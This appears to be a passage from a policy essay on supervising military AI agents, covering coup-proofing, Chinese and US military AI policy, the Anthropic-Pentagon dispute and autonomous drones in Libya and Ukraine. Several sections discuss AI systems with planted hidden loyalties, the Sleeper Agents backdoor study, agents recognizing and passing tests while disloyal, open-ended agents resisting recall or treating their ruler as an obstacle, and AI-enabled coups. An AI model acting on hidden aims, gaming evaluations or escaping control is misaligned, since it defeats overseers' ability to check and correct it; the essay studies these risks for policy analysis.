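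Soldiers want to avoid needless risks to their lives, so they often ask for overwhelming force. An AI agent has no life to lose, so it has less reason to overstate the force a mission needs. This suits civilian leaders, but it also removes a source of warnings against reckless wars.

Feaver lists six ways to monitor soldiers, most of which have a counterpart for software:

| Method | With an army | With an AI agent |
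|---|---|---|
| Delegate less | Rules of engagement, approved plans | Limits on network access, targets and spending |
| Offer incentives | Less intrusive supervision in return for good conduct | No clear equivalent for a bounded agent |
| Screen candidates | Selection and promotion of officers | Tests before use, which the agent may recognize |
| Rely on outsiders | Journalists, think tanks, rival services | Outside auditors, if the government admits them |
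| Inspect | Audits, hearings, required reports | Logs of every step, replayed missions |
| Take authority back | Transfer of the job to another agency | Cancelled credentials, an off switch |

Software is harder to supervise than complete logs make it look, because a staff can't read everything that 1,000 agents do in a day. The officers who run the agents will also have interests of their own. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, expect that officers who see new technology eroding their autonomy will bargain tacitly over how much the president commits to a crisis. Officers who run agents could bargain the same way over what the logs record.

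Feaver limits his model to countries whose soldiers accept that civilians may punish them. He calls a coup the ultimate form of shirking, because the agent becomes the principal. Many autocrats have to plan for a coup.

### Weaker armies in return for obedience

Between March 1949 and the end of 1980, officers and others attempted 55 coups in Arab states, and about half succeeded. Syria alone had 15 successful coups before Hafez al-Assad seized power in 1970. He was still in power when Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) examined how he, Saddam Hussein and the Saudi royal family had lasted so long. Coup-proofing means the actions a regime takes to prevent a military coup. The three regimes gave the most sensitive posts to relatives or members of a trusted group, built a second army to counterbalance the first, and set several security agencies to watch the soldiers and one another. They also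 encouraged technical expertise in the regular army and paid for all these measures.

The practices that make a coup harder to organize also reduce military power. Talmadge (2015), in *The Dictator's Army*, traces this effect through four kinds of practice: promotion, training, command and the handling of information. A ruler who fears a coup tends to promote loyal officers over able ones, restrict large exercises, make officers wait for orders from the top and discourage them from talking to each other.

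Rulers who guard against coups withhold the shared data and wide authority that an open-ended agent would need. They would more likely give each service its own agents with narrow tasks. They would accept being militarily weaker to keep control, which counts against the assumption that states seize every available advantage.

The preference can change in wartime. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge 2013) finds that Iraq fought much better late in its war with Iran, after Saddam changed his view of the threats he faced and altered all four practices. Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, and Iraqi forces retook it in less than two days in April 1988. A ruler who fears defeat more than a coup may loosen control over AI agents too.

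Coup-proofing does not make a ruler safe either. Coups in the region became rarer between 1950 and 2013, but *The Myth of Coup-proofing* concludes that the underlying risk stayed high and that the methods mainly delayed coups. In June 2023, for example, the Wagner Group, a private army that had fought for the Kremlin in Ukraine, seized a military headquarters in Rostov and drove towards Moscow. It turned back after a negotiated deal. Vladimir Putin had tolerated Wagner, which was useful partly because it stood outside the regular chain of command, but that independence also let it rebel. An AI force that answered to one trusted associate would carry a similar danger.

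### What the Chinese army's newspaper prints about AI

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) serves the Chinese Communist Party rather than the state. Political commissars work beside its commanders, and its highest authority is the party's Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) describes "intelligentization", the integration of AI into the forces, as one of Xi's top priorities.

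Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles in the PLA's official newspaper. Articles that explicitly leave the final decision to a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Coverage of AI also grew, from 967 articles to 2,513, so the share that do this rose only from about 4.7% to 6.1%. The usual argument for human authority is that a machine cannot bear responsibility for war. Operational language is more than 20 times as common as the language of party control, though a writer can defend party control in operational terms.

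South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander* reports that Chinese engineers gave an AI supreme command in large computer war games but confined it to the laboratory because of the principle that "The Party commands the gun". The restriction is good evidence of a political limit on machine command, but published research cannot show what the army does in secret.

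Xi's purges could instead make China rely more on military AI. By August 2026 only two of the commission's seven members remained, Xi and a career discipline inspector who had never commanded troops in the field. Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul argued in Foreign Affairs that Chinese leaders may turn to AI decision-support systems to compensate for officers they don't fully trust. *The PLA and Mission Command* likewise expects Chinese soldiers to depend more on central orders and automated decision-making, and warns that this could expose them to cyberattack.

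Lim doubts that AI can fill the gap. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to exaggerate their units' readiness, and planning software would learn from those reports. New disciplinary rules at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results". Systems that rely on sensors, such as those that track submarines, are much less affected. In roughly 57,000 articles on AI, command or party control, Lim found none that connected fear of the purges to bad military data. The writers may not have noticed the connection, or censors may not allow them to publish it.

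Distrust can also create an open-ended objective inside the security services. An agent told to find every disloyal officer can never finish, because there might always be another. If its operators measure success by the number of suspects it finds, as American commanders in Vietnam measured it by enemy dead, the agent will have an incentive to treat ordinary complaints as treason. Even without such software, Stalin had thousands of officers shot in the 1930s for suspected disloyalty.

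### Soldiers who refuse

Rulers have sometimes given orders that their forces would not carry out. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and other commanders obeyed. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government, but officers of the KGB's Alpha group declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Refusal can stop a seizure of power, but usually only if enough people refuse.

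Suppose a ruler needs 20 units for an illegal operation, and each commander decides independently and has an 80% chance of obeying. The chance that all 20 obey is

$$0.8^{20} \approx 1\%.$$

If copies of one AI model run all 20 units, and the model has an 80% chance of obeying, the chance that all 20 units obey is also 80%. If four independent models ran five units each, with the same 80% chance per model, it would fall to 41%. Real commanders watch each other and tend to join the side that seems to be winning, so the contrast would be smaller in practice.

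Machines could also reduce the number of loyal men a ruler needs. Quinlivan calculates that if every man aged 20 to 39 from Assad's Alawite minority joined the security forces, they would supply 13.7 guards per 1,000 Syrians. Keeping order during an internal conflict may take 20 per 1,000. On the same assumptions, Saddam's tribe, about 0.1% of Iraqis, could supply only 0.139 per 1,000. To provide the equivalent of 20, each of those men would have to run about 144 machines that each did the work of a soldier. This is a future possibility, because drones are much better at watching and killing than at searching houses or guarding crossroads.

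### The case against perfectly obedient machines

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help someone seize power, which has so far required the cooperation of many people. If AI could replace soldiers and officials, a head of state could make the systems openly loyal to himself and do without that cooperation. A company executive or an official could instead plant a secret loyalty in a model, which might pass it on to later models it helped build. A small group could also keep the best systems for planning, hacking and weapons design to itself.

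They recommend that AI systems obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and that auditors search models for hidden loyalties. They also recommend that developers protect models against tampering and share powerful capabilities among several institutions, and that governments divide control of military AI so that no single person can direct enough of it to take over.

Some of these safeguards have drawbacks. A model that judges whether an order is lawful has some authority over the person who gives it. After a disputed election, two people might each claim to be the lawful president. An enemy could also fake evidence of a coup to make a country's agents stop work. Feaver holds that in a democracy "civilians have the right to be wrong", so soldiers should carry out foolish orders after advising against them. An agent would have to distinguish a foolish order from an illegal one. Sharing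 capabilities more widely also gives thieves more places to steal them.

The danger is also less immediate than it may seem, because armed machines still need fuel, electricity and maintenance, and the people who provide them can refuse. But someone plotting a coup needs only enough machines to last a few days if everyone else then accepts the new government.

One commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a plotter who uses AI to seize power has to trust it and can't easily have other people check it, so any systems with aims of their own could take power instead. If the systems handed power back to the plotter, that would be some evidence that their makers had made them obedient.

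### When a ruler cannot tell the difference

A ruler who fears disloyal officers has a reason to want machines that need fewer people, but that fear gives him no reason to want machines with wider aims. The best agent for him would carry out a limited task without a crew, such as disabling four radars, and then stop. An agent that pursues its side's advantage without limit could come to treat him as an obstacle, for example if he wanted to make peace.

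Two AI agents may behave identically until their circumstances change. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour. The researchers planted it deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often it arises by itself.

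Suppose 10% of the agents a ministry considers have a hidden aim. If a test catches 90% of these and passes every loyal agent, only about 1.1% of the agents that pass are disloyal. If most disloyal agents recognize that they are being tested and the test catches only 10% of them, 9.1% of the agents that pass are disloyal, which is barely better than with no test. Rulers who keep their security services apart to prevent coups will make hidden aims harder to find, because engineers who discover one may be afraid to report it or may have nobody outside their own agency to tell.

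### Several principals at once

Authority over an American soldier already passes through several parties, though Feaver's model has only two sides, civilians and soldiers. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* describes the public delegating power to the government, which delegates the use of force to the military. Principals can also disagree, as when MacArthur used an ally in Congress against the president.

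When a state uses an AI agent, the company that built the model also has some control over it. The company decides through training what the model will refuse, and may be able to update or withdraw it. The ministry that runs the agent controls its instructions, data and network access. The leader gives the orders but usually learns only what the ministry reports. The ministry might grant wide access because it expects narrow orders, while the leader gives a broad order because he assumes the ministry has limited the access. The agent would then have both an open-ended objective and wide access, a combination nobody had knowingly approved.

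One remedy is to let any of the three stop the agent but require all three to approve a wider aim. If each wrongly approves 5% of the time, independently of the others, all three will wrongly approve about one request in 8,000. But if each also has an independent 5% chance of wrongly stopping the agent during a campaign, the chance that at least one does is 14%. Few commanders would accept that risk, so the always/never dilemma remains.

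A ministry at war would particularly resent a company's power to stop the ministry's agents. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in 2026 over which military uses the company could forbid, and the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 includes language on the chain of command. A ministry can escape the company's veto by running its own copy of a model on its own computers, but doing so also removes a check on its leader.

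The agent still has to recognize who may command it. If it obeys whoever holds the right credentials, conspirators who steal them can use it at once, whereas the Soviet plotters of 1991 had to persuade the Alpha group. If it obeys one named person, it may refuse the lawful successor. Requiring several office-holders to approve its orders, and letting a court or parliament replace them, would protect against both problems, but only in a country where the leader can't replace the judges first.

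## What governments require of military AI in writing

An agent that answers to a leader, a ministry and a company can end up with wider powers than any of them intended, unless someone writes the limits down. Governments have published rules for military AI since 2012, and many more since 2021. They ask for great speed, and some state aims of their own that have no end point. But in the main public documents, no government asks for an agent with an open-ended objective, and the most detailed document requires something close to a bounded mission.

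### Stop or ask

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires testing to give the Pentagon enough confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match what its commander and operator intend. A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or get more input from its operator before continuing. If it has lost its radio link, it can't get that input and must end the engagement.

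The commander chooses the limits, however. A drone sent to hunt radars for 40 minutes in one coastal sector meets the rule, but a drone sent out for a month over a whole sea could also meet it if the commander intended that.

The directive limits targets mainly through its definitions. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon, which keeps a human in the loop, can select individual targets or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank. A missile sent after one flotilla is therefore semi-autonomous, while a missile sent after any ship of a certain class is autonomous. An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. The officials must review the weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. This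 is a useful check on missions that widen a little at a time.

The main exemption from the senior review is for weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or mass attacks under an operator's supervision, as Phalanx does. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for other weapons. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, said the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but "appropriate" is a flexible term with no fixed level for every case, according to an American government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service.

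The policy also addresses the always/never dilemma. It requires the services to minimize failures, but explains that this means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level, not eliminating them by never letting a weapon fire.

The directive's exclusions are its biggest gap for AI agents. It does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines or systems that are not weapons, so it covers neither the agent that the Army wants from ECHOTRIBBLE nor an agent that only drafts campaign plans. Yet militaries are most tempted to give agents open-ended objectives for cyber operations and planning.

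### What the January strategy demands

On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and tells the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean that a system pursues the aims its makers intended. If Hegseth means this, he is accepting agents that may not carry out orders as intended. But managers also use the word for agreement between offices, and his sentence comes in a passage about cycle times and adoption rates. He doesn't define the word, so a programme manager could quote the sentence in either sense to a tester who wants more time.

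The strategy launches seven projects. One, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for work ranging "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Another project is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons within hours. In June the Pentagon announced that it would field a network of agents for battle management and targeting. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the network would keep human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

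Hegseth wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. That leaves little time for tests. Suppose an agent exceeds its orders once in 1,000 missions. To have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, testers need $n$ runs such that

$$1 - 0.999^n \ge 0.95, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \approx 3{,}000.$$

If the tests took up all 30 days, that would be 100 runs a day. Engineers can easily manage this in a simulation, but not with real missiles.

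The strategy also lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not fixed by statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so in principle the board might waive parts of it, although the directive allows only the deputy secretary to waive the senior review. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers under the directive, but it is unclear whether that would include a waiver by the new board.

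Hegseth's stated goal is "Military AI Dominance", which is open-ended because rivals keep improving. He sets this goal for the department, however, and doesn't tell anyone to assign it to an AI system. The more immediate danger is his plan to base funding mainly on how much people use an AI system and how it affects missions. A team that asks for narrower missions may get a smaller budget.

### "Any lawful use"

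Hegseth also gave officials 180 days to start putting "any lawful use" terms into the department's AI contracts. Under such terms, a company can't forbid a military use that the law allows.

According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass domestic surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon retaliated with measures that Liang calls unprecedented, including labelling the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued. In late March a federal judge in California blocked the measures while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

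Anthropic's condition on weapons limited how much a machine could do without a human, not how broad its aim could be. It would not by itself have stopped an officer from asking Claude for ways to weaken an adversary everywhere, as long as people made the final decisions to strike. The Pentagon wanted to decide for itself which lawful uses to allow, but it did not publicly ask for agents with unlimited aims.

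Terms that allow "any lawful use" still bar unlawful uses. The law of war restricts attacks much more than it restricts data theft or access to foreign networks, so these terms leave more room for open-ended objectives in intelligence work than on the battlefield.

### Steerable and controllable

On 5 June, President Trump signed a broader order, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), or NSPM-11. In it, he tells the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt the best available models "without delay". He also promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", an aim that no government could ever finish achieving.

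The same order requires every AI system these agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one keeps performing well outside the conditions its makers had in mind. Steerability means people can shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues the objectives they give it. A perfectly steerable agent would pursue an unlimited aim as faithfully as a limited one, so requiring steerability does not limit a mission.

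Controllability is more restrictive, since it requires monitoring as well as the power to correct. Unlike Directive 3000.09, NSPM-11 covers cyber agents. Less than six weeks after Trump signed it, the Army asked for bids on ECHOTRIBBLE, whose agents are to report as little as possible and erase themselves afterwards. The Army would struggle to explain how it could monitor the results, though it might argue that triggers set in advance give it enough control.

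Trump also told the agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or substantially change one without the government's approval. This stops a company that might sabotage a system, but it also removes one of the few outsiders able to stop a misused agent. As far as the law allows, the agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the order's policies, with exceptions lasting up to a year. A company that insists on limits like Anthropic's could lose its contracts under this rule even if it wins in court.

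NSPM-11 replaced President Biden's October 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance. That guidance listed forbidden uses of AI, such as removing people from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The public text of Trump's memorandum has no such list, though it comes with a classified annex. It calls for more research on controllability, common testing methods and a test range for AI. Agencies can say they have met the requirement until someone sets a measurable standard for it.

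### The missing update

NSPM-11 required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon appears not to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the public rule. It may have updated the directive without publishing the new text, since it must report changes to the defence committees of Congress within 30 days but need not tell the public. It also withheld its April 2026 targeting doctrine from the public.

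Members of Congress worried about the deadline from the start. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Hegseth how the new version would stop autonomous weapons from hitting American troops. He also warned that an ally might close its bases or airspace to US forces after an accident, so an enemy would have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one.

Horowitz is calmer in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, where he says he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it fields and thinks Congress could do more good by requiring human judgment by law. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on AI might be out of date within six months. The Patriot record only partly supports Horowitz's trust in the military, because commanders took authority back only after Patriots had shot down allied aircraft.

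A Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator has always been in the loop, but the directive expressly covers weapons with no human in the loop. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the existing definitions need an update because people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes the larger change of treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon in its own right. Targeting agents would then come under the stop-or-ask rule even if they ran on a server far from any missile. Cyber agents would remain outside the rule unless the Pentagon also dropped the exclusion for them.

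### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, to supply drones and robots to all the services. He said that war is changing faster than the process that supports it, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A small office called Project Agincourt has until 1 October 2027 to prepare the command.

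Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) explains that the president can create the command on his own authority, but the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander, and Congress may have to grant the powers over budgets and buying that Hegseth wants. If Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", the project's leaders wrote in a memo of 30 November quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). They plan to send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January.

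The memo also gives the command's approved mission, which is to build large numbers of affordable unmanned systems quickly, deliver "persistent combat power" and win "the cost exchange", meaning that the enemy's losses should cost more than the command's own. Each drone can have a narrow task, but a force of many thousands will need software to assign those tasks, and the mission statement quoted in the memo includes nothing about how people will supervise it.

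A separate Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone weapons shows how an office can speed up approvals while leaving the rules in place. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials must treat delay as an operational risk. They must explain any refusal in writing and generally finish legal reviews within ten days. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same weapon for the same use unless something important has changed. This last rule is sensible, but an official who is unsure now has more reason to approve a request than to refuse it.

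### What Congress might put into law

On 10 June the Senate's armed services committee approved a draft of the 2027 defence act that would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law, making its rules harder to waive. Liang reports that the draft would require that people be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene, and take manual control if something failed. The weapons would have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft also forbids using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

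The Senate Armed Services Committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, so it was not trying to slow the department down. The committee's summary includes permission for a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. According to PolicyRisk, the head of that command would also be the main authority for testing such systems in operational conditions. A commander whose job is to field drones quickly would then help decide whether they are ready. The Pentagon's independent test office, which has no stake in fielding them quickly, faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

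The House Armed Services Committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. One section covers deploying AI models rapidly, and another requires the department to update its policy on autonomous systems. In November, negotiators were still working on a text acceptable to both chambers, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*, so the Senate's limits were not yet law.

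### Allies, China and Russia

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in October 2021. Under the reliability principle, every application should have explicit, well-defined uses. Under the governability principle, people should be able to switch off a system that behaves in ways they did not intend. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles contain very similar wording, as does the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the US State Department issued in November 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service, 58 states had endorsed the declaration a year later, not including China or Russia.

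The phrase "explicit, well-defined uses" weighs more against open-ended objectives than any other in these texts. "Maximize our advantage" could hardly count as a well-defined use. But an official could approve "support for campaign planning" as one, and then let the agent pursue almost any aim its operator typed in.

Britain's policy of June 2022 does not rule out AI in weapons, but it requires human involvement suited to the context when a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets. Since November 2024, a Ministry of Defence directive has set out how the ministry's teams should apply the policy's principles. British officials decide what involvement suits the context, much as American officials decide what is "appropriate".

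In a paper for UN talks in July 2022, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five features:

- they are lethal;
- no human controls them at any point in the task;
- nobody can terminate them once they have started;
- they kill regardless of conditions and targets;
- they learn from their surroundings and expand their functions beyond what people expect.

The third and fifth features are close to what people fear from an open-ended agent, which has a reason to resist recall and to acquire new abilities. But if a weapon must have all five features to count, the ban would cover almost nothing. It would not cover a swarm that killed everyone in a city if an operator could call the swarm back. Under China's paper, a highly autonomous weapon is acceptable if people can suspend it at any time and it complies with the law of war.

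Russia argues that existing law is sufficient and opposes a new treaty. Its diplomats accept that humans should control these weapons, but want each state to choose the form of that control.

### Geneva, November 2026

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also includes the 1996 rules on self-destructing landmines. By 2025, an expert group's draft included limits on the weapons' targets, duration, area and scale, with self-destruction or self-deactivation where needed. These limits are very close to a bounded mission, though they do not cap the effect.

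In November 2026 the convention's members met to decide what to do with this work. About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. All 128 members have to agree, so any one can block a decision. A proposal by Brazil, Austria and five other states to start formal treaty negotiations failed.

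As a compromise, the members gave the experts two years to write an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states had voted for negotiations in a General Assembly committee a month earlier. Some opponents already apply similar limits to their own weapons, so their opposition has more to do with who should set the limits than with the limits themselves.

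| Document | Limits on the machine | Ways round them | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Finish within the intended time and area, or stop or ask | Urgent waivers; excludes cyber and non-weapons | Binds the Pentagon until it rewrites the text |
| US AI strategy (January 2026) | Lawful use | A board can waive non-statutory rules | Order within the Pentagon |
| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | Reliable, robust, steerable, controllable | No measurable standard in the public text | Presidential order that outsiders cannot enforce in court |
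| Senate draft of the 2027 defence act | Supervision, means to intervene, records, no AI decision on nuclear launch | Negotiators may drop or weaken them | Law only if Congress passes it and the president signs |
| NATO principles (2021) | Well-defined uses, an off switch | Members apply them as they see fit | Political commitment |
| UK policy (2022) | Human involvement suited to the context | Officials judge the context | Government policy |
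| Political Declaration (2023) | Well-defined uses, an off switch | No inspections | Not legally binding |
| China's paper (2022) | No weapon that nobody can terminate or that expands its own functions | A weapon may need all five features to count | Negotiating position |
| Russia's position | Human control | Each state chooses the form | Negotiating position |
| Geneva mandate (November 2026) | Still to be written | Any member can block agreement | Undecided |

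### Are such texts cheap?

A sceptic would say that governments write these documents to reassure the public and can ignore them in a war. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon would not say whether any weapon had ever gone through the senior review in Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon was little more open three years later, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). American officials have also said they may have to build lethal autonomous weapons if rivals do, and the directive would not stop them.

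Some of these promises also forbid things that governments don't want. China, for example, gives up little by rejecting a weapon that nobody can terminate. Such a promise is weak evidence of restraint, but it may still be good evidence of what a government wants to buy. Documents written for contractors are better evidence, because officials have less reason to use them for show. In the ECHOTRIBBLE papers, the Army asked for far less human oversight than its public principles suggest, yet it still specified triggers, a defined effect and an end to the mission. The public and private texts differ much more on how independently a system may act than on how broad its aim may be.

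Written rules matter more when money depends on them. Suppose a contractor could save an amount $c$ by leaving a reliable stop function out of a drone. Let $d$ be the chance that tests reveal the omission, $q$ the chance that officials then refuse to buy the drone, and $V$ the value of the contract. As in Feaver's account of soldiers who shirk, the contractor cuts the corner if

$$c > dqV.$$

With $c$ at $10 million and $V$ at $500 million, the contractor will include the function as long as $dq$ is above 2%. Tests that catch only half of such omissions are more than enough if officials always refuse a weapon that fails. But routine waivers can undo the effect of good tests. If officials waive 97 of every 100 failures, the expected penalty drops to $7.5 million, which is less than $c$, and the contractor leaves the function out.

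MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect in September 2026. It requires a person to review and approve any change that AI makes to safety-critical code, and it requires teams to record which models they used. An inspector can check compliance with both requirements, but nobody can easily check whether human judgment was "appropriate".

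The Anthropic dispute is further evidence that written terms matter, because the Pentagon would have had little reason to fight over the company's two conditions in public and in court if they had no practical effect. But the administration's main changes in 2026 all make it less likely that anyone will lose a contract because of a written limit. The proposed cut to the independent test office would lower $d$, and the board that waives requirements could lower $q$.

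## Autonomous weapons in recent wars

Under the Pentagon's directive, commanders decide how long an autonomous weapon may operate and over how wide an area. Recent wars give some evidence of what commanders choose when an enemy jams their radios. To separate what a machine did alone from how broad its aim was, it helps to ask who set the area, the time, the kind of target, the particular target and the end of the mission.

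For older weapons, these questions are easy to answer. Israel's Harpy, a drone developed in the 1980s, circles over an area for up to nine hours and dives onto any air-defence radar it detects. People choose the area and the kind of target, fuel limits how long the Harpy can search, and the Harpy picks the particular radar. Newer drones use cameras and image recognition, which can make worse mistakes. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints an article from The Verge in which the analyst Zak Kallenborn points out that a child in the street doesn't carry a powerful radar, but that software could mistake the child for a soldier.

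In 2021 the ICRC said that armed forces mostly used autonomous weapons briefly, against military objects, away from civilians and under close supervision. Some drones used in recent wars do not fit that description.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2020, forces of Libya's UN-backed government broke out of Tripoli and pursued the retreating troops of a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar. A year later, a UN panel of experts reported that uncrewed aircraft or lethal autonomous weapons had hunted down Haftar's forces and their supply convoys. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. It said operators had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without needing a data link.

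The panel described how operators had set up the drones, but it did not say whether any drone had killed anyone or had attacked without a link to its operator. Several news outlets nevertheless suggested that machines might have killed people on their own decision for the first time. The Verge took the panel's phrase "significant casualties" to mean Haftar's troops, but the panel was describing his Pantsir air-defence systems.

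Trimble notes in the Aviation Week article *UN* that the panel's footnote cites a single confidential source. Jack McDonald of King's College London told The Verge that the Kargu-2 could work autonomously, but that nobody outside knew whether it had. He also pointed out that missiles and howitzers were used in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute any deaths to one weapon.

In Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021), unnamed sources said the drones flew themselves only as far as the target area, where operators decided what to strike. Ismail Demir, then Turkey's head of defence procurement, denied the panel's account in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. The manufacturer, STM, also denied it, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021). Yet STM's marketing described onboard algorithms that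 respond to targets such as vehicles and people. A manufacturer has reason to exaggerate autonomy in its marketing and to play it down after a UN report, so neither of STM's statements is strong evidence.

Witnesses could not have determined whether the drone chose its own targets either. UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* points out that an autonomous drone looks the same from the ground as a piloted one. The Libyan case is therefore good evidence that a drone advertised as able to choose targets reached a battlefield, but weak evidence that it chose any targets there.

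### Keeping a lock after the link fails

Russian and Ukrainian forces jam radio signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Both sides now routinely use software to overcome the jamming. An operator finds a target through the drone's camera and marks it, then the software steers for the last few seconds and keeps following the target if the link is cut. Soldiers call this "last-mile autonomy". Russian developers likewise say their Tyuvik drone strikes by itself, but only after an operator has determined the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

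With last-mile autonomy, a person answers almost all five questions. The software can lose the marked vehicle behind a tree and hit another one by mistake, but it has no authority to look for a better target.

The software is also cheap. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module for $150 and up, and says that it multiplies the hit rate by two to five while adding 10% to 20% to the cost of a drone. On its least favourable figures, the cost per hit falls by 40%, because

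$$\frac{1.2}{2} = 0.6.$$

These figures come from a seller, but the module would still be worth buying if it performed far worse. A module that adds 20% to the cost pays for itself once it raises the hit rate by more than 20%.

In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry said that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, but it gave no starting number, so the number of strikes is unknown. The ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes a trial of guidance modules from seven companies. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six companies passed by hitting the vehicle in at least two of three attempts, and the ministry's testers recommended buying their modules.

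That is a low standard for a weapon that will fly thousands of missions, because a module that hits only half the time has an even chance of passing. The trial also measured whether a drone could hit the vehicle in front of it, not whether it could tell an army vehicle from a civilian one.

### Who picks the lorry?

It is harder to say who picks the target when a drone flies far behind the front. *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (Konyk, 2026) reports the ministry's account of drones that strike more than 50 kilometres beyond the front line. Planning software first chooses a route around Russian air defences. In flight, the drone works out where it is by comparing its camera images with stored satellite images. It locks on automatically when it recognizes the type of equipment or structure its operators have designated. The ministry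 says the software also spots decoys by comparing their shape, surface and engine heat with those of real equipment.

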